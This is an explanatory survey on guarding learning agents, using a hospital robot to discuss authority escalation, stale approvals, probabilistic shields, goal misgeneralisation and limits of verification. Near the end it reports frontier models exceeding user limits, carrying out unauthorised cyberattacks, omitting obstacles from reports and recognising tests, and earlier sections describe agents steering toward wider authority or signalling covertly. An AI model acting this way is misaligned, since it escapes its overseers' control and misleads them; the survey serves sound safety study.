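The hardware that carries out a goal can also change while the goal's name stays the same. If a technician replaces the robot's ultraviolet lamp with a chemical sprayer, *disinfect* stays in the catalogue and all 60 pairs still pass. But disinfecting an empty room may no longer be safe, because the next person to enter could breathe the fumes.

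Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but no measurements, so their paper doesn't establish how often real grants go out of date or how often a strict envelope would interrupt users with requests for approval. They also give no method for choosing the ceiling B. If B permits nearly everything, the theorem still holds but isn't useful.

### Evidence that the agent produces itself

People often give an agent more authority once it has performed well. The hospital, for example, might let its robot disinfect after 500 successful deliveries. This is a sensible precaution against an incompetent robot, but it does not tighten the security bound, because a badly trained learner could make 500 good deliveries and then misuse *disinfect*. The hospital's worst-case bound therefore has to include all 45 pairs from the first day.

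Zhang and Zhang prove a general version of this. Their analysis starts with the agent's initial authority, adds any authority the agent could earn through behaviour already open to it, and repeats this with the enlarged authority until nothing new appears. If the agent can earn everything up to B, the analysis can't support a bound below B. A scheme that promotes agents through several stages therefore guarantees only the limit of the highest stage an agent can reach through its own conduct, whatever its current stage.

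A tighter bound requires evidence that the agent cannot produce. For example, the hospital could require an inspector's signature before the robot may disinfect. The robot's bound then stays at 42 pairs until the inspector signs, as long as the robot can't forge or obtain the signature by itself. A test that only the hospital can run would also work if the robot can't influence the result.

Evidence from the agent's own work still reduces the risk of ordinary mistakes, because most incompetent robots would fail before completing 500 deliveries. But this evidence accumulates, so active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any authority that the agent hasn't used for a while. This limits exposure to accidents, but the worst-case bound stays the same because the agent could earn the authority back.

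### Approvals that outlast their purpose

Authority can also grow without any formal promotion. Many coding agents ask the user before running a risky command, then store the answer so that they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight such agents handle approvals. For four of them, they measured how many later actions would need approval from a new user but would go ahead without it after 64 ordinary tasks:

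| Agent | What a stored approval covers | Later actions that no longer need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Any command with the same beginning | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. The users had knowingly given every approval, but probably hadn't intended the approvals to add up to this much authority.

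These leftover approvals made several agents more vulnerable to attack. Matching approvals more precisely reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the same command can do something different once the files it uses have changed. Limiting each approval to the current task eliminated reuse between tasks, but users then have to approve the same action again in the next task, which stored approvals are meant to avoid.

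*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor that withdraws permissions during a task. In one example, an agent changing a time limit in one file needs temporary access to a second. The monitor grants the access, withdraws it when the relevant tests pass, and blocks any later attempt to use the old permission.

Santos-Grueiro compared this monitor with one that gave the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Agents completed the tasks equally well under both. This monitor rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other allowed all 10. In a separate test of writing to files with expired permissions, this monitor allowed none of the six forbidden writes, while the other allowed all six. These small, controlled tests show that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse old permissions.

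If a system runs several requests at once, the monitor might approve a write, withdraw the permission before the write happens, and still let it go ahead. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires such a system either to process the requests as if they came one at a time or to check the permission again immediately before each effect.

### What to check again after a change

Some changes to the hospital robot leave the containment proof intact, but others make even a recent test result irrelevant. Adding a sixth goal raises the number of state-goal pairs from 60 to 72, so the old test leaves 12 untried. With the original five goals, a sensor that adds a fact to the state, such as whether the door is locked, doubles the number of states to 24 and pairs to 120. If nobody updates the table after the sensor is added, the guard finds no matching row and the robot waits in every state.

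| Change | Proofs and tests that it voids | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the learner | Any verification of the old network, and failure rates measured on it | Containment and the test of all 60 pairs, if training can't alter the guard, table or state record |
| New goal in the catalogue | The catalogue claim, the completeness of the 60-pair test, and any mask stored by position | Containment, as long as the guard's table gains no unapproved entries |
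| New tool behind an existing goal | Estimates of the goal's effects, the search for routes around the guard, and the hospital's reasons for authorising the goal | The proof that the guard passes only goals whose names are in the table |
| New sensor, or a retrained vision network | The measured error rate of the state record, and any shield whose model assumes the old sensor; also the table and its tests if the state gains a new fact | The proof that the output is authorised for the recorded state |
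| Edited guard | The containment proof for the running code, all tests of the guard, its mutation results, and its comparison with the proved model | Any verification of the network by itself |

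## Judging whether the guarantee holds in untested environments

Suppose a second hospital buys the robot and adopts the same table of 45 authorised pairs, but has different rooms, lighting and patients. Nobody has tested the robot there. Containment still holds, as long as the same guard runs on working hardware and nothing bypasses it. The proof covers every state and every proposal, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about the building.

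The hospital also wants the authorised goals to be safe, and this does depend on the building and the people in it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains why robots differ from ordinary software in this respect. Engineers judge ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it, but a robot works in an environment that its designer knows only in part. At the second hospital, each claim about the robot therefore needs different evidence:

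| Claim | What it assumes about the environment | Evidence needed at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is in A(s) for the recorded state | Nothing | The installed program is the proved one |
| The recorded state is true | The sensors work as well in these rooms | New measurements of the sensors' errors |
| The authorised goals are harmless | People, rooms and equipment are like those the table's author had in mind | A fresh review of the table |
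| A shield keeps accidents unlikely | The shield's model describes this building | New data, or a model broad enough for both buildings |

*Containment Verification* (2026) places similar limits on its guarantee for AI agents. The guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through a verified boundary. The formal proof does not cover timing, hardware or side channels (unintended ways information can leak). It also does not cover whether the agent's words are truthful or manipulative, because a checker would have to interpret them. For the robot, containment covers the choice of *ask*, but not whether the question frightens a patient.

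### When the recorded state is wrong

Suppose the robot's detector misses one person in 100. In those cases, the state record describes an occupied room as empty, and the guard authorises *disinfect* if the robot is in normal mode. Containment still holds for the recorded state. If s is the true state and r is the recorded one, the proof establishes the first of these statements, but the hospital wants the second:

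> guard(r, p) ∈ A(r)
>
> guard(r, p) ∈ A(s)

The second follows from the first whenever A(r) is a subset of A(s). An error in the record that only removes options therefore can't cause an unauthorised action. If the detector mistakes an empty room for an occupied one, the robot only loses the chance to disinfect it. A wrong battery reading doesn't change which actions are authorised, because the table doesn't depend on the battery.

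A well-trained learner doesn't help if it reads the same faulty record. Suppose the robot visits 40 rooms a day, 10 of them occupied, and proposes *disinfect* whenever the record describes the room as empty. It will start disinfecting an occupied room about once every ten days. If 30 of the 40 rooms are occupied at the second hospital, this will happen about three times as often. The risk per disinfection rises even more, from about one in 301 at the first hospital to one in 34 at the second, if we ignore false alarms. The detector's miss rate could also change, for example if patients at the second hospital sleep under thicker blankets.

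A badly trained learner can raise the risk of a missed detection by proposing the same action repeatedly. Suppose it keeps proposing *disinfect* in an occupied room, and the detector takes a new picture each time, with an independent 1% chance of missing the person. The chance of at least one miss in 100 proposals is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At one proposal a second, 100 proposals take less than two minutes. The guard should therefore refuse *disinfect* for some time after any picture that shows a person.

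If the errors were independent, requiring three empty pictures in a row would reduce the chance of missing a patient in all three to one in a million. But a patient under a blanket may be invisible in every picture. A different kind of sensor, such as a pressure mat in the bed, would probably help more than extra pictures. A nurse could also check the room and lock the door.

Proving the detector correct probably isn't possible, because "this bed is occupied" is a semantic property. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), such properties usually have no analytical form, so formal verification often can't be applied to them. The hospital therefore has to measure the miss rate again in each new place the robot is used.

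### Steering towards larger authority sets

The hospital authorises *disinfect* in only three of the twelve states. If training rewards disinfecting, it will also favour choices that lead to those three states. Suppose a visitor is sitting with a patient who is about to leave for a scan, and each *ask* makes the visitor go away with probability 0.3. After five questions, the visitor has left with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Once the patient has gone too, the room is empty and the guard authorises *disinfect*. The robot has then driven a visitor out even though every action it selected was in A(s).

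The learner could also change the record without changing the room. If the robot waits where a curtain hides the bed, the detector may record the room as empty. This is more serious because the robot can then disinfect an occupied room.

A ban on all steering would be too strict, because a useful robot has to influence its state. A robot in maintenance mode, for instance, may need to ask a technician to return it to normal mode before it can deliver anything. The hospital can instead use more specific remedies:

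- Make the extra authority depend on something the learner can't influence, such as a cleaning schedule that a nurse has signed.
- Record the robot's recent actions in the state, and withhold *disinfect* for half an hour after it has questioned anyone in the room.
- Limit the number of questions. With one question per visit, the chance of driving the visitor out falls from 83% to 30%.
- Stop rewarding the robot for disinfecting rooms that it has emptied itself.

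Fixed code can enforce the first three for every learner, whereas changing the reward only makes steering less likely. It is also sensible to review the table assuming that the learner will reach any state its authorised choices can lead to. If *disinfect* would be unacceptable after some of the histories that lead to a state, the state needs to record the difference.

### Shields when outcomes are uncertain

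A shield can prevent some kinds of steering because it takes account of where an action leads. The original shields guarantee that a system never enters an unsafe state, provided their model lists every possible outcome. This guarantee is often unattainable. For example, if somebody might step out of any doorway, however rarely, every route carries some risk of a collision. Researchers have therefore built shields that limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

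Judging each action separately isn't enough to enforce such a limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must take a final step with a 10% risk, but can first take up to two optional risks of 10% each. The total risk is 1 − 0.9^2 = 19% with one optional risk and 1 − 0.9^3 = 27.1% with both, so a 20% limit allows only one. An older type of shield, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it increases the risk by more than a set factor. If the factor is two, the shield permits both optional risks, because each raises the future risk only from 10% to 19%. To enforce the limit, a shield has to record whether the agent has already taken the first risk.

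#### Known probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget. They assume that the model has finitely many states and that the engineer knows the probability of every transition that matters for safety. An algorithm first calculates β(s), a close upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from each state s. Unsafe states have β = 1. The budget starts at the permitted risk p. With each action, the agent also chooses how much budget it will have in each state that could follow, subject to two conditions:

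> average budget after the action ≤ current budget
>
> budget in each following state ≥ β of that state

For example, suppose a robot with a budget of 0.05 is about to enter a corridor. The corridor will be clear with probability 0.9, in which case β is 0.01, or crowded with probability 0.1, in which case β is 0.3. The action needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039, so the shield permits it. With a budget of 0.03, the shield would block it.

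The theorem is that any policy that follows these rules, and chooses based only on the current state and budget, reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. This is because the average budget never rises above p. An unsafe state requires a budget of 1, so reaching unsafe states with probability above p would require an average budget above p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six simulated environments, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5%. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and testing, and earned more reward than two standard methods that build the safety constraint into training. It sometimes learned slowly. In one task, the agent had to get past lava while 4% of its moves went in a random direction. An unshielded learner immediately settled on the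 direct route, which was too risky, while the shielded learner took much longer to find a safe way round.

#### Why the agent has to declare its risks

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield which observes only what the agent has done so far can't both enforce a limit on the probability of an accident and leave every policy within that limit alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each offering a safe action and one that always causes an accident. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. When the agent proposes the dangerous action in one room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield permits the action in both rooms, the probability of an accident can exceed the limit. If it blocks the action in either room,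 it interferes with the policy that takes the action only in that room, which was within the limit.

The budget avoids this problem because the agent has to divide it before the coin toss. An agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but it can't assign 1 to both.

For agents that declare nothing, Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield permits risky actions until the agent's own choices have used up the limit, so it can permit too much risk overall. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about choices it hasn't observed, which makes it safe, but in their tests it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. They also build shields from logs of what an agent has tried, adding a permission only if the total risk stays within the limit. These shields are safe and permit more, but may need a lot of data.

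Adding permissions between runs is safe, but adding them during a run may not be. If the shield in the two-room example were updated during runs, it would permit the dangerous action in whichever room the agent entered. Each update would pass its own safety check, yet the agent would have an accident on every run.

#### Probabilities estimated from samples

An engineer rarely knows the exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from repeated trials of each action in each state. They calculate an interval for each probability and design the shield for the worst values within those intervals. They prove that if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield stays within the permitted risk. The engineer chooses the confidence level at which the intervals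 contain them all.

If a collision never occurs in N trials, the upper end of its interval is

> 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all the intervals together. Then τ = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. After 100 trials without a collision, the shield still has to allow for a collision probability of about 10%. After 10,000 trials, this falls to about 0.1%.

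Samples alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. If the minimum is 1%, and the outcomes already observed account for more than 99% of the probability, no other outcome is possible. A 1% minimum could be hard to defend in a hospital, where a patient might collapse in a doorway once in 100,000 passes.

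Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three environments, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with 95% confidence overall. The robust shields met the safety requirement, while shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed it with small and moderate samples. With few samples, the robust shields were so cautious that they reduced the reward, and sometimes the intervals were too wide to construct a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 18%. The evidence for very low failure rates therefore comes mainly from the theorem.

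The confidence level also affects the total risk. If the permitted risk is 1% and the intervals are wrong with probability up to 5%, the overall probability of an accident could be as high as 6%. In the example with 1,000 transitions, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 37% more trials for the same upper limit on the collision probability.

Samples from one hospital still aren't valid in another, but an engineer can widen the intervals to cover both. If the collision probability in a doorway is at most 2% in every ward where the robot might work, a shield built for the range from 0 to 2% covers all those wards. The wider range makes the robot more cautious, and someone still has to justify the 2% bound.

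A shield that starts without any model can't give this kind of guarantee. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that learns a model from the agent's experience and permits untried actions so that the agent can keep exploring. It greatly reduced the number of accidents during training, but the agent may have to make a dangerous mistake before the shield can block similar ones.

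### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

Some researchers want to extend model-based guarantees to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, presents a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or similar assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the intended use. The robust shield roughly fits this description, with its intervals as the world model and its risk limit as the specification.

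In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro also argue for proofs about physical machines, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make harmful DNA. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to fully specified systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

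He also objects that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Finally, he objects that a buyer with a valid proof still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

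A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* calls part of this argument a straw man, because the proposals concern narrower questions than whether any given DNA is safe. This is a good objection, because a guard that restricts a synthesiser to an approved list of sequences needs no model of the human body. But whoever approves the list must still decide which sequences are safe, just as the hospital has to decide which goals are safe. Dickson's point about inspecting the machine also applies.

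Dickson also says the programme's supporters mostly promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe disputes this, pointing out that a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on the model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall bound is then slightly above 1%, and better evidence for the model would lower it far more than a stronger proof would.

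In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dickson that biology is too poorly understood for such proofs. He supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

A later defence of the programme, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats Dickson's article and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques. Some of the discussion that followed concerned over-approximation, the use of a model that includes everything that could really happen and perhaps more. In a comment on the defence, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and precise enough to be useful. A respondent concedes that most of the proposals are at an early stage, but defends some of them, particularly the use of AI to improve software security. In another comment,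 a critic asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

Over-approximation can work for a narrow physical question. Suppose the hospital robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake to a halt in half a second, covering 0.25 metres. If nobody on the ward moves faster than 3 metres per second, a person can cover at most 1.5 metres in that time. A robot that always brakes when someone comes within 1.75 metres will have stopped before they touch, provided its sensors detect the person without delay. The model doesn't have to predict where people will walk. But if the model must also cover a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the robot has to brake whenever someone comes within 5.25 metres, and it could hardly move on a busy ward.

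The hospital can limit how many questions the robot asks and have staff approve the wording, but it can't prove that no question will upset anyone, because nobody has a limit on how a patient might react that is comparable to a speed limit.

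## Judging what the learner pursues among its authorised options

Even if every authorised goal is harmless by itself, the learner decides which one the robot pursues and when. Containment doesn't restrict these choices, so it doesn't prove the claim about ends, which is that the robot's behaviour never serves a purpose missing from its list.

### Unlisted ends and authorised goals

Suppose training produces a policy that selects *recharge* in all twelve states. The hospital authorises *recharge* everywhere, so the guard passes every choice and the robot never delivers anything. Of the 5,832,000 policies that comply with the hospital's table, 4^3 × 3^3 × 3^6 = 1,259,712 (21.6%) never select *deliver*.

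Removing *recharge* from the rows for a high battery wouldn't help, because the robot could *wait* instead. A table of permissions can only forbid actions, so it can't make the learner work while *wait* remains an option. If deliveries matter, fixed code has to select *deliver* or call a porter once an order has been pending for half an hour.

A learner can also serve an unlisted end through the order and timing of its authorised goals. If disinfecting takes 20 minutes, a robot that always disinfects before it delivers can make medicine 20 minutes late. A robot that asks staff questions only during the shift change may get hurried answers. When there is no work to do, *wait* and *recharge* are equally harmless, but a robot could use ten choices between them to send an observer any of 2^10 = 1,024 messages.

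A robot that always recharges may be avoiding deliveries, or training may just have rewarded a full battery. The hospital can test these explanations by changing the circumstances, for example by emptying the list of orders if the learner can also observe it. A robot that then leaves its charger, and goes back when an order arrives, is probably avoiding deliveries. But like goal recognition, such tests only compare explanations that somebody has thought of.

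### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

A learner can also come to pursue the wrong thing without anyone intending it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but earns little reward there because it acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

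One of their experiments used CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Go right" and "get the coin" therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

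Throughout the experiment, the agent used only the game's ordinary controls. A guard that authorised those controls would have allowed every move, and a proof of containment would have held on every level.

The agent might have learned to run to the wall instead of simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent's network also estimated future reward. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The part of the network that chose moves and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so someone who inspected only one part could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

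More varied training reduced the problem. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information there.

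Varying the training levels works best when the designer knows what the agent might confuse with its goal. In CoinRun, the researchers knew this because they had set up the confusion themselves. A hospital might not notice that rooms were empty in training only when the robot's battery was high. The robot could then learn to disinfect when its battery is high, and leave empty rooms dirty when it is low.

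Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure goal-directedness directly. Their method compares how well two kinds of model explain a path through a grid. One is an agent heading for some square, and the other is a device following fixed local rules. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from an agent, whether it led to the right square or the wrong one. For an agent that got lost in a new situation, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, but it needs a list of possible goals, which here were the accessible squares. The researchers say such a list is hard to choose for larger problems and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

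### Rules that language models learn from refusals

In 2026, Qin and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their small language models. Summarising past refusals might have taught a model the operator's rule or just made it more cautious. A further test separated the two explanations by adding permitted actions that resemble forbidden ones, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a secret one. A model that had learned the rule would accept these actions, while one that was merely more cautious would refuse them.

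With its own rule, Mistral chose forbidden actions in 11% of cases, compared with 86% when it had no record of refusals. But it also needlessly avoided 26% of the permitted actions, while with a general instruction to be careful it avoided none. For the other two small models, results with their own rule were statistically indistinguishable from results with the general instruction.

However, the content of the rule may matter for some tasks. In another of their experiments, Mistral's rule reduced forbidden choices on a set of software decisions from 14% to zero, while a rule derived from refusals with shuffled reasons left them at 14%. The set had only fourteen decisions.

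Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no errors of either kind, even without a rule, so the test can't show what rule those models follow.

### Whether a program can check for unlisted ends

A proof would be better than guessing from examples, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits what any automatic checker can do. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input–output behaviour has a given property, such as selecting *deliver* in at least one state, unless all programs have that property or none do.

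*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof. For the *deliver* property, take any program X and any input w, and write a new program for the robot:

> Run X on w. If it ever finishes, ignore its result and select *deliver*.

The new program selects *deliver* if X finishes and never selects anything if X runs forever. A checker that could always correctly determine whether a program selects *deliver* could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The same construction works for other properties, with another behaviour replacing *deliver*.

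The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but particular programs can still be checked. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always meets a given standard for its outputs. They argue that engineers can instead start with a finite set of parts that provably meet the standard and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

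*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of a network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs. For the hospital robot, this means checking twelve states. A learner that remembers its last ten states has 12^10, or about 62 billion, possible histories, which would take about a minute to check at a billion a second. With twenty remembered states, it would take about 120,000 years, so a property can be decidable and still take too long to check.

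Melo and colleagues also point out that loops can break the guarantee. Even if a language model always finishes each reply, a program that keeps calling it may never stop, and a standard for single replies may not cover the whole run. A limit on the total number of steps ensures that the system finishes. This makes it possible in principle to check the system's behaviour, but doesn't ensure that the behaviour is good.

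Some ways of combining parts lose properties that matter. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. The average is then not the best route for the combined goals, even though each original route was best for its own.

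It is also debatable whether Rice's theorem applies to traits such as being moral or contained. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the theorem can't settle in general whether such traits are decidable, so deciding them may be possible. In any case, the theorem is about a program's inputs and outputs, while an end may also depend on the surroundings. For example, a policy of always recharging prevents deliveries only on a ward where orders are waiting.

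The lack of a precise definition is a more immediate obstacle to the claim about ends than Rice's theorem is. Melo and colleagues propose a filter like the hospital's guard, in which a function judges each output, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining this function. The hospital's table can serve as the function for containment. To judge ends, the function would have to determine whether a whole day's choices served an unlisted purpose, and the hospital has no precise rule for that.

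The hospital could instead make a claim about behaviour by specifying a set of acceptable policies. A program can then check whether a given policy is in the set. However, it may not be possible to train the learner for that set. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem that, in any finite environment, some sets of acceptable policies don't correspond to any reward function that scores each step separately.

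For example, suppose the hospital wants its robot to keep to the same side in two corridors, so that people know what to expect. Left in both is acceptable, and so is right in both, but the robot may not switch. Let r₂(L) and r₂(R) be the rewards for left and right in the second corridor. Left in both must score higher than left then right, and right in both must score higher than right then left. The reward from the first corridor cancels in each comparison, which leaves two requirements:

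> r₂(L) > r₂(R)
>
> r₂(R) > r₂(L)

No reward can satisfy both. The engineer can solve this by recording in the state which side the robot took in the first corridor.

### What a fixed set of test questions covers

An operator who can't define the forbidden ends might still check whether a system behaves like one already approved. For example, the operator could ask the same questions every month and investigate if the answers change, in case a supplier has replaced the model. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea using 24 multiple-choice questions on topics such as planning and when to refuse a task. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24, so the test would not have detected a switch from one to the other.

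The results also stayed the same over three repetitions and when the researchers added an instruction that emphasised efficiency. But *Governed Individuation* acknowledges that the correct answer was always option A, so a program that printed "A" 24 times would also have matched. The result is weak evidence about how similar the two models are, because the questions were too easy to separate any two competent models.

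It does illustrate what Qin and colleagues call the coverage bound, which is that a fixed set of tests certifies only the behaviour the tests cover. If a tester tries the hospital robot only in its six normal-mode states, 3^6 = 729 compliant policies can give the same results in those states and still differ in maintenance mode. A harder set of questions might distinguish the two language models but would leave other behaviour untested. Qin and colleagues recommend using such tests to detect changes and relying on signed permissions outside the model to establish what it may do.

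### Frontier models and authorised scope

Recent experience with the most capable language models suggests that training alone doesn't reliably keep an agent within its authorised scope. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the user's limits. It could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also failed to report its actions accurately in some tests.

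Persistence is useful, which is part of the difficulty. OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up too early, and its head of safety systems said it was hard to do this while keeping them in scope. A hospital would face a similar problem if it rewarded its robot for never abandoning a delivery, because the robot might learn to keep trying when it should ask.

The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, which is the relevant case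 for judging training alone, but the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The release therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem, especially since a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

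These faults need different remedies. A guard can block an outside tool that the user hasn't authorised. But the agent is authorised to send progress reports, so a guard that checks only for authorisation would pass a report that leaves out a known obstacle, even though the omission could mislead the user into approving the next step. To catch the omission, somebody has to compare the report with an independent record of what the agent did.

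### When containment is enough

Qin and colleagues argue that an agent's authority should rest on a boundary outside the model. They consider alignment necessary, but say it shapes what an agent will choose and can't establish what it is able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolating its models during research. It also says isolation alone isn't enough for highly capable models. OpenAI adds monitoring and relies more on alignment as it gives a model wider access.

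How much a system needs beyond containment depends on what its authorised options can do. Let h be any series of authorised choices, including choices to do nothing. Containment is enough if

> harm(h) ≤ the most harm the operator can accept, for every h.

If this holds, it doesn't matter what the learner is pursuing. The condition is stronger than requiring each option to be harmless on its own, because permitted steps can combine into something forbidden and small delays can add up.

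Nobody can check the condition one series at a time. The hospital robot makes 200 decisions a day and always has at least three authorised goals, so there are at least 3^200, or about 3 × 10^95, possible series of choices a day. But a simple rule can limit the harm from all of them. If a porter takes over every order that has waited for half an hour, the robot's choices can delay an order by at most half an hour plus the porter's walk. This may be acceptable for clean linen but not for blood needed in surgery.

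| System | Worst result of authorised choices | Is containment enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that sets a room between 18 and 22 °C | Somebody is slightly uncomfortable | Yes, unless the room holds something sensitive to heat |
| Hospital robot with porters as a backup | Late deliveries, dirty rooms and annoyed visitors | Probably, if staff notice and step in |
| Coding agent whose changes all need a person's approval | A harmful change that the reviewer misses | Only if reviewers can reliably find such changes |
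| Agent that may run any command on a computer with internet access | Almost anything the computer can do | No |

The last agent's goal matters a great deal, and its competence adds to the risk. Langosco and colleagues note that an incompetent agent mainly causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad results.

An engineer can make safety depend less on what the learner pursues by splitting a powerful option into weaker ones. "Run any command" might become "run the tests" and "edit files in this folder", with a person's approval required for anything else. The agent will get stuck more often. The tests must also run without network access or passwords, because an agent that can edit the files can change what the tests do.
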